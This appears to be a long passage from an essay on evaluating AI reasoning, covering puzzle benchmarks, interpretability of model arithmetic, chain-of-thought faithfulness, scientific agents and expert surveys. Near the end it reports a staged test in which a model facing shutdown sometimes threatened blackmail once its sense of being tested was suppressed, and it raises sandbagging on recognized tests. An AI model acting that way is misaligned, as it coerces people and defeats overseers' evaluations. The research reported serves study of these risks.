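*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, the model reliably handled up to 100 pairs with a boat for four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets 100 pairs over in 197 crossings. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is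 far shorter but few sequences of moves are safe.

For Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues worked around the limit on output length by asking for only a few moves at a time and giving the model the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved discs back and forth indefinitely. The researchers take this as evidence of a limit in the model's thinking as well as its output. They are probably right that output limits don't fully explain the failures, but an eight-disc puzzle takes at least 255 moves, and the model can make a mistake on any of them even when they are split into short requests.

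### Solving the puzzle with a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. He concluded that the models understood the algorithm and that the original test had measured their ability to write out a long list of moves.

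Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model can produce one without understanding the problem. They compare using tools to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. The point is fair for Tower of Hanoi, a standard exercise in programming courses. But it also weakens their own test with the supplied algorithm, because a model that learned the algorithm in training gains little from seeing it again.

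They tried to address this by supplying an algorithm for the less familiar Checker Jumping, and it didn't help there either. But that algorithm is a search, which tries one move after another and backs out of dead ends. Carrying it out by hand may take many more steps than the solution itself, so this control is weaker than it looks.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided familiar puzzles by generating random formulas made up of many terms. A model receives all the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to identify the next term. It must first cancel out the effect of every earlier term, so the work grows with the number of terms. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

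| Earlier terms | Model | Correct without tools | Correct when it can run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 127 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 |
| 255 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the last test with tools were server errors.

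Koplow and colleagues then ran a control to test whether writing a program helps a model by encouraging orderly thinking, even if nobody runs the program. They let two smaller models solve a step with code, then left the working program in view but switched off the ability to run it. On the next step, with three chances to revise, both models were right less than 1% of the time, so the benefit had come from running the code.

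The models could therefore work out what to compute but couldn't reliably carry out a long computation in text. That is a weakness, but calling it an inability to reason seems too strong. It also matters less for most practical purposes than it did in 2025, because many models now run in harnesses that can execute code.

### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong rule. Mitchell's group studied this with a simpler version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on one set of ARC puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

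In the group's version, ConceptARC, each puzzle is about one basic concept, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked people and three reasoning models, including o3, to produce the grid and state the rule in words. When they got the grid right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. For the models' other correct grids, the rule they stated was either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept.

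In this test, the models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour (such as 8 for light blue). In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Claude gave a rule much like those people gave. o3 gave a rule that didn't describe the examples correctly but happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule, which used the numerical values of the colour codes, fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

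When the models received pictures instead of text, they got far fewer grids right. But sometimes they stated the intended rule and then failed to carry it out, for instance because they had misjudged the size of the grid. So accuracy alone may overstate a model's abstract reasoning on the text version and understate it on the picture version.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 text puzzles right and states the intended rule for 56 of those, which is 70%. With pictures it gets only 20 right but states the intended rule for 50. Its accuracy is four times as high with text, yet it found the intended rule almost as often with pictures. (The 70% is from the study, and the other numbers are invented.)

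All this assumes that the stated rule is connected to how the model found its answer. Mitchell points out that the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, even when both were wrong. This is good evidence of a connection, but a model could produce the grid first and then describe it. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings to find out which happened.

Treating every unintended rule as a failure is also a little harsh, because a solver whose rule fits all the examples has made no logical mistake. People would presumably also look for numerical patterns if they saw digits instead of colours. But people are likely to use the intended rule elsewhere, so a model that finds a different one may surprise them when the task changes.

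### Mitchell's recommendations

Mitchell published *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* in *AI Magazine* in 2026. She had already set out the principles in her lecture, where she said that researchers should be aware of their own tendency to see human qualities in machines; be sceptical of every hypothesis, including their own, and run controls for other strategies that could explain the behaviour; test new variations of the items; be curious about mechanisms; distinguish performance from competence; and analyse errors and value negative results.

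In her own work on variations, she used letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" She and Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, while the GPT models of the time did much worse.

She illustrates the difference between performance and competence with babies who don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist. Later researchers argued that the babies do know, but forget to search or can't yet coordinate the movements.

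By these principles, the Apple study did well to vary the size of each puzzle while keeping the rules fixed, and to record where each solution went wrong. But the team would have discovered that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible if it had first run an ordinary search program on them. The dispute that followed is the kind of exchange Mitchell wants more of. She complains that AI conferences look down on replications as "incremental".

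Mitchell's recommendations favour sceptics less than her reputation might suggest. The one about performance and competence can just as easily count in a model's favour, as the picture version of ConceptARC did. In an interview published as *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she told Benjamin Riley that she wasn't one of the "die-hard AI haters", and that she didn't think language models yet had the world models and the skill at analogy needed to deal with novelty. The mathematical proofs of the following months make that second view harder to defend, at least for mathematics.

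### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Some researchers think that tests like these are still unfair to machines. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone made this argument about many comparisons of human and machine vision. Changes to a picture too faint for people to notice could make a network mistake one object for another, and many people concluded that networks see nothing like the way we do. Firestone replied that the difference might come from physical limits, such as those of the human eye. Our eyes see sharply only at the centre of gaze, so a person may avoid being misled by a pattern just because they can't see it.

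He suggested giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In an earlier experiment, he and Zhenglong Zhou limited people to the labels available to a network. They showed people pictures that seem meaningless but that the network confidently labels as objects, and asked them to choose a label. People chose the network's label more often than expected by chance.

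Few studies of language models meet this standard. Shojaee and colleagues report no human results on their puzzles, and few people would probably write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. A fairer version of ConceptARC would give some human participants grids of digits. Researchers who study animals already accept part of Firestone's argument. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a set of principles, similar to Mitchell's, that includes evaluating a system in ways that suit its modalities and limitations.

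The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of treating human minds as the standard for all others. In the first, people overlook an incidental feature of a test that hinders a model but wouldn't hinder a person. The argument over whether to ask models about grammar or measure their probabilities was partly about this form of bias. In the second, people decide that a model has no real competence because it succeeds differently from humans, even if its method works well.

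Mazes illustrate the second bias. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) is subtitled "High Maze Accuracy Does Not Imply Visual Planning". BFS is breadth-first search, which checks every place reachable in one step, then every place reachable in two, and so on. If a model turns the picture into a grid and searches it this way, its score is poor evidence that it plans visually. But breadth-first search always finds a way out if there is one, so it would be strange to say that the model can't solve mazes.

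Clever Hans shows where this tolerance should stop. His method was a problem because it failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer, not because mathematicians don't use it. The network that looked for rulers would also fail at a clinic that photographed every lesion with one. Prediction depends on knowing how widely a method works, and altered tasks are a good way to find out.

There is also a risk on the other side, because an ingenious defender of a model can blame any failure on the test. A claim of hidden competence is much more convincing if the model succeeds once the supposed obstacle is removed. In River Crossing, models succeeded when researchers used a puzzle that has a solution. The evidence from Tower of Hanoi supported the claim only partly, because the models could write a program to solve the puzzle but still made mistakes when they had to list the moves a few at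 a time.

### Failures that newer models have overcome

Mitchell's essay says that the puzzling failures of language models "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". Such failures do persist, but some of the best-known examples have gone away.

Critics used Blocks World for years to argue that language models can't plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on such tasks. The length of Gemini 3.0 Pro's written working grew in proportion to the plan's complexity, and summaries of it show the model going through the blocks in each stack one by one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the three-pair River Crossing puzzle that the models in Apple's study had failed to solve.

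Progress on mazes has been less even. In *From Pixels to BFS*, GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes with a medium amount of reasoning, 92 with a little, and 15 with none, so anyone who tested it only without reasoning would have badly underestimated it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 4, and its successor, Opus 4.7, about 30. A failure that one company's models have overcome may therefore persist in another's.

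The models that Utsho, Koplow and their colleagues tested in 2026 still had trouble with long computations when they couldn't use tools. Those models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may get further before they fail. But any solver that makes mistakes and can't correct them will fail on a long enough Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

A newer model may pass an old test without reasoning better, because models can train on an altered task once researchers publish it. The kiwi problem has been in print long enough that a model might have learned to ignore the small kiwis. Anyone who wants to repeat that test needs a new irrelevant detail.

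## Looking inside the model for the mechanism

Many researchers use "reasoning" to mean a process. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes it as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. On this view, a pupil who copies the right answer to the kiwi problem from a neighbour hasn't reasoned, so right answers alone can't show whether a model has.

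Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the problem to coaching somebody over the phone in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* A fitness trainer tells a client to do ten crunches. The client makes some straining noises and says "done", but the trainer cannot tell whether the client did the crunches.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that a grader can't tell from the record of a single run whether an agent's answer depended on the data it analysed. Even a complete record, with every command, every result and the final answer, could have come from an agent that would have changed its answer if the data had been different or from one that would have given the same answer regardless.

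A second run with different data could tell the two agents apart, which is why altered tasks are useful. They show what an answer depends on, but not how the model reached it. To learn more about how the model reached its answer, researchers read what it writes beforehand or look at its internal activity.

### Reading the model's working

Researchers call a reasoning model's written working faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Calling the text "reasoning" already suggests that it does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked this kind of naming in 1976. He advised researchers who had named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034" instead and see if they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

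One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to add something that could change its answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models frequently left them out of their reasoning. If a model answers B without a hint and C with one, and argues for C only from the facts of the question, its reasoning omits why the answer changed. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives a cruder example, a model that says yes to any question about prime numbers, regardless of the reasoning it has just written.

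Researchers can also delete parts of the working. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions, and deleting half the steps hardly hurt performance. The deleted steps may still have been real, because a model that adds up a column twice can lose either addition and still reach the same total.

Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes substitute for written steps. Kambhampati concludes that the text is more like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter. He thinks models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

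It is unclear how far this applies to the best models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the failures Apple reported came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have. The blogger Sean Goedecke objects to another 2025 study, in which small models did worse as soon as a problem needed slightly more steps than their training examples. He doubts that we can learn much about large models from a toy one, partly because he thinks reasoning probably requires language.

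Outsiders can't easily settle this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, although Bubeck said the company had released the chain of thought itself and that anyone could look at it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity. They look for patterns that stand for particular concepts, trace how one pattern leads to another, and change a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected.

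Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model used two routes in parallel, one that roughly estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly.

Suppose the estimate puts the sum from 88 to 97 (an invented range). The other route adds 6 + 9 and gets a last digit of 5, and the only number in the range that ends in 5 is 95. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate can still lead to an exact answer.

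But if somebody asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to learn to add on its own.

Claude's description of its method is therefore wrong, but this doesn't mean that all written arithmetic is made up. Claude gave the description after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, it might well have used those steps.

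The two methods can even lead to the same mistake. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model that estimated ten too low. Longer numbers would be a better test. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, but a model with only an estimate and a last digit would need an estimate accurate to within about five, even when the sum was a hundred million. It would probably fail at sums that large unless it wrote out its working.

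The same research found that Claude's written reasoning only sometimes matched the computation inside the model. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer. However, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours.

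Goodfire's later paper *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* shows that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from a different company, adds in a similar way. Asked to name the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

Llama represents each number as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. For 17, the hands point to 1, 2, 7 and 17. To add 6 and 8, the model adds them separately on each clock. The ten-hour clock gives 4, so the sum could be 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the hundred-hour clock points somewhere near 14. Goodfire's researchers suspect that the model uses the small clocks because the large one is imprecise. If so, its method is much like Claude's, which combines an estimate with an exact last digit.

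Llama uses the same mechanism for numbers, days of the week and months, so a way of adding that hardly anyone would use can still be quite general. The researchers call their account incomplete because they had to make the circular patterns many times stronger than normal to change Llama's answers in their experiments.

### Silent steps in newer models

The most ambitious follow-up, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), looked for internal patterns that stand for words a model could say later, whether or not it does.

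A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. The researchers measured how a small change to this list affects the final layer's lists for that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

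Multiplying a list by $J_\ell$ and turning the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer, ranks the words that this activity tends to lead to. Averaging over many texts picks out patterns that generally tend to lead to words, rather than those that did so in one text.

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the rankings showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, though the model wrote only 49. The rankings could have tracked the calculation without affecting it, so the researchers also changed the patterns. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced its "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

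On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then its number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "ant" pattern already contained some "6".

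This is good evidence against the idea that models simply recall memorized answers, at least for short problems. A model that had memorized "49" could give that answer without using 21 and 42. But a three-step sum is much simpler than a mathematical proof. When a swap failed, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the method may have missed the relevant pattern, since it can find only concepts that correspond to a single token.

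The researchers also suppressed the strongest of these patterns throughout a text. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on multi-step problems fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. Its score on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps. This may explain why studies of written working have conflicting results. A model that can solve a short problem without writing out the steps may not need the text, so deleting or replacing it does little harm. When the model can't keep the intermediate results in its internal activity, the text can store them instead.

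Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, to review the study. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, he finds the evidence for a working memory compelling and expects the method to be useful but limited. He also reproduced some of the findings on an open model. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, a critic named Hoel objects that an older method already reveals much of the same structure, and that open models don't divide clearly into the stages Anthropic describes. Even if he is right, the swap results would still hold, because his objections are about how special the "workspace" is.

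### Agreeing on what went wrong

Most people who evaluate models can't look inside them, so they often read a model's written reasoning and sort its mistakes into categories. This is only useful if different readers would put the same mistake in the same category.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tested this on maths solutions by 12 models in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was right and looked for several kinds of failure, including one that Beesetty calls Compositional Collapse, where a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers and two other models judged 179 of the same solutions.

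Beesetty measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people who guess will sometimes agree. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. On whether the answer was right, the three sets of raters agreed with the inspector at kappas from 0.85 to 0.93. On whether the failure was Compositional Collapse, the kappas were only 0.05 to 0.35. For the 142 answers that the native speakers judged wrong, the results were:

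| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Inspector: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

The inspector and the native speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 cases, or 50.7%. The inspector said yes 66.2% of the time and the native speakers 36.6%. By chance, they would both say yes in 24.2% of cases and both say no in 21.4%, which adds up to about 45.7% with rounding. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

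Beesetty found that people can agree on the reasons for a failure well enough to score them. He had a second native speaker for each language judge the same 142 solutions. On the 121 where both speakers gave a definite verdict, the two sets of people agreed at a kappa of 0.66. He then gave the inspector model the same instructions as the people, and its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so the original prompt had caused most of the disagreement. The low kappas also concern a single label, and other kinds of failure may be easier or harder to recognize.

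A flawed question can mislead even careful readers. In the Bengali and Chinese versions of one problem about dogs, the translation left out the words saying that some puppies had spots. Models correctly worked out from the translated text that 11% of the puppies were spotted, but the answer key said 89%. Of the 32 affected solutions, the inspector diagnosed Compositional Collapse in 27, while the two sets of native speakers did so in 4 and 8.

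### Whether scientific agents use their evidence

Scientists care about process because it affects whether they believe a result. Kevin Jablonka, who studies AI in materials science, told Science News that you typically can't trust a result unless you trust how someone reached it. He and N. M. Anoop Krishnan led a benchmark that scores what agents do with evidence as well as their answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in an unknown solution.

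Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps in a sample of the agents' written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on, and marked which steps referred to which. In 53% of the records, the agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it. In 68%, it ignored evidence it had gathered. It revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%.

Ignoring evidence didn't always lead to failure. It was most common in routine computational work (82% of records), where the best agents came close to perfect scores on some tasks. It was less common (60%) in problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, where agents did much worse. An agent can probably skip a reading without harm when it is following a fixed recipe, but not when it is trying to identify an unknown ion. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for human chemists.

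The labels seem fairly reliable, since people who checked 25 of the records agreed with Claude 96% of the time. But the labels only describe what the agents wrote, and an agent can use a result without mentioning it or mention one that didn't influence its answer. The three models are also old, with the newest dating from September 2025.

A model's written working may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Zhang and Li changed the evidence instead of relying on the working. They used newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and chose 18 multiple-choice questions about data from single cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the relevant evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

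The Claude agents were 95% accurate with the original data and still 83% accurate without any data. When the evidence was reversed to support a different answer, they followed it in 61% of runs. They passed all three checks only 41% of the time: they answered correctly with the original data, reacted when it was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

In one run, the agent was asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The right answer was PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

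Sticking to the original answer was partly defensible, because the agents had to pick one of the options and a good biologist might also distrust data that contradicted a textbook. But most of the agents that did so never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore already analyse the data, and what they knew about the genes had probably kept them from following it.

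### When the mechanism matters

Many useful things work without anybody knowing how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, relies on statistical associations that seem to work, though nobody knows what they are. Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to complain that they do it for the wrong reasons.

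This position is convenient, but there are also two arguments for it. If two models gave the same output in every possible situation, neither could do anything that the other couldn't, whatever happened inside them. Evidence about mechanisms is also often weaker than the results people might use it to dismiss. For example, software checked every line of the Riemann proof, while the best internal swaps fail on 30% of simple two-step questions.

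But nobody can test a model in every situation, and the mechanism is evidence about the untested ones. That evidence matters more when the model's answers are hard to check. If a computer will check the answer, as with a formal proof, the mechanism hardly matters to the person who needs the theorem, and Jablonka's rule is too strict. The rule makes more sense in chemistry, where checking a result may mean repeating months of laboratory work.

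Even if nobody will check the next answer, a success rate may be enough when that answer resembles the ones already tested. The gene questions show what can go wrong when the answer is different. An agent that relies on memory will do well on data that agree with the textbooks, but may fail a researcher whose data show that the textbooks are wrong. Someone who knows that memory competes with the data can foresee this failure, which an accuracy of 95% would not reveal, and can try to prevent it by hiding the names.

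Zhang and Li learned this without opening the model. They needed to know what the answers depended on, and changing the data was enough.

Looking inside a model is more valuable when the model might behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off patterns of that kind, it sometimes did threaten blackmail, though switching them off may have affected more than its suspicion that the scenario was staged. This was a test of behaviour, not ability, but a model that recognized a test of its abilities could similarly perform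 below its ability. Rewriting the questions wouldn't reveal this if the model recognized the new versions too.

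## Surveys and interviews of experts who disagree

In September 2026, Sara Talpos of the science magazine Undark asked five experts whether AI can ever match human intelligence, and their answers differed widely. Differences in training between fields such as linguistics and computer science don't fully explain this, since Melanie Mitchell and Anima Anandkumar, both computer scientists, also disagreed with each other.

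### What the Undark experts count as intelligence

The linguist Emily Bender was the most sceptical, according to Antipov's *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026), a Russian summary of the interviews. She sees no convincing sign of thinking in language models because, in her view, a system can handle words well without knowing what they mean.

Mitchell gave the example of a broken dishwasher. ChatGPT gives repair instructions that include pressing the red button to the left of the door, but the machine has two red buttons there. A person could probably work out which one to press by looking at the dishwasher, but Mitchell isn't sure the model could apply its own advice. She thinks researchers are too quick to separate reasoning from acting in the world and dealing with people. Someone who can't repair a car can still find a good mechanic, describe the fault and negotiate help, and she thinks current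 AI is much worse than people at this.

Anandkumar defines intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. AI systems already do both, so she sees no reason to deny that they are intelligent. Her evidence includes a weather model she helped build, which runs tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods. She says such models can also be more accurate, and she doesn't mind that they work nothing like a human forecaster.

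The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that any single ability should be called "intelligence". People have many skills, and some conflict, such as pursuing a goal quickly and exploring with no obvious benefit. A small child may explore this way for hours, dropping things and opening boxes just to see what happens.

Most of these examples come from the expert's own work. Anandkumar builds scientific models, Gopnik studies children, and Bender studies how people find meaning in text. So an expert's training may explain which evidence they find interesting better than it explains their conclusion. The examples also hardly conflict, since a model can forecast storms well and be unable to do kitchen chores. Anandkumar could accept everything Mitchell says about the dishwasher and still call the weather model intelligent.

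Downes (2026), in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, complains that most of the five experts call human and machine intelligence fundamentally different without explaining why. If Bender thinks people attach meaning to words and models don't, Downes wants to know how people do it, and he suspects nobody knows. This is a fair complaint about the theory, but it doesn't undermine Mitchell's example, because a tester can check whether a model presses the right button without knowing how people choose.

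### Discovery and membership of a scientific community

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement prompted another argument about what models lack. A few days later, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that success in mathematics doesn't carry over to discovery in the sciences. Collins thinks intelligence belongs to groups more than to individual brains.

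Collins uses English as a comparison. Nobody spoke it before there were groups of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how it changes. People pick up a group's knowledge by immersion in its talk and activity, much as a thermometer takes on the temperature of its surroundings. Language models have absorbed so much text that they can nearly pass as members of these groups. But scientists at the frontier meet problems nobody foresaw and have to invent new language for them, and he argues that a system outside the community can't take part in that.

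Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries in what he calls a closed space, where somebody has already fixed the rules or cleaned the data. He includes chess, mathematical problems and protein folding in this category. In the 1980s, people claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins replies that BACON was given data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what counted as data.

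Collins would accept perfect mimicry regardless of what happens inside the machine, whereas some researchers want an account of the mechanism. He says that if everyone he has ever met turned out to be an unconscious zombie, they would be good enough for him. His claim is therefore testable in principle. A laboratory could let a model read its messages and join its meetings for a year, then see whether the scientists had taken up any concept the model proposed.

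If they had, Collins could object that the model still hadn't handled the equipment, because he thinks immersion includes a group's activity as well as its talk. But then the obstacle would be access, which people can change. His wording also allows for this, since he answers "Not yet" when he asks whether anyone can build a machine that mimics people well enough.

### What the surveys compare

A few people can't show whether field affects how experts judge AI, because they differ in so many other ways. Surveys could do better, and there have been several. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed AI researchers for a panel report in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning in June 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential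 Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on or study machine learning. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* in October 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Main subject | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 475 people | The future of AI research | AI researchers |
| Forecasting panel | 339 experts on the panel | AI's future abilities, use and effects | Computer science, AI industry, economics, policy |
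| Severin Field | 111 people | Advanced AI and its risks | Academia, industry, AI safety |
| Early-career mathematicians | 268 graduate students and postdocs | AI in mathematics | Mathematicians |

None of these studies adequately tests whether a person's field explains their view of model abilities. To do that, researchers would have to ask mathematicians, programmers, lawyers, linguists and cognitive scientists the same questions about what models can do now.

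In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area. The survey had no comparison group from other fields, so it can't show whether AI researchers are unusually doubtful.

The mathematicians' survey is more about AI's consequences than its abilities. About 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. A student might say this because models prove theorems, or because departments are hiring fewer people for other reasons. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its mathematics papers on October 6, so those papers can't explain their pessimism.

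The forecasting panel comes closest to a real comparison. In its first three waves, the institute asked precise questions about future events and let people express uncertainty by giving several percentiles. Murphy and colleagues then split the variation in the forecasts into two parts. If $X$ is the outcome and $i$ is the person forecasting it,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid i)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[X\mid i]).$$

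The first term measures how unsure the average person is, and the second measures how far apart people's central expectations are. Suppose one expert expects a model to score 40 on a test, another expects 60, and each has a standard deviation of 10. Each term is then 100, so uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the variation. The actual split was 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement.

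Field doesn't seem to explain much of that 51%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of its four groups on each relevant question, which made 408 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would look significant by chance, and 32 did. The institute calls this similar to chance, which slightly understates the gap. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But the same people answered many related questions, so the comparisons aren't independent, and field may have a small effect or none.

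A lack of significant differences could also mean that the groups were too small. In the second wave, 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers took part (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). With 60 people in each of two groups, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation between their averages. But a gap of that size would account for only about 6% of the variation among the people in the two groups. The panel could therefore have missed modest differences between groups, but nearly all the disagreement would still be within them.

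This is decent evidence against the popular idea that economists doubt AI while its developers believe in it. It is less informative about the fields in this report, because "industry" and "policy" are kinds of employer, and the institute chose people whom policymakers would consult about AI, which probably leaves out most linguists and lawyers.

Severin Field's survey is also limited because he split people by job. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. He asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Academics averaged 2.40, industry professionals 2.29, and AI safety researchers 3.57. But the safety group probably had only seven people, since every average he reports for it is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them had also come through the fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey.

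Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event, the audience estimated on average a 50.5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2%. Their median was 5%, so a minority with very high estimates had pulled the average up.

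### Experience with current models

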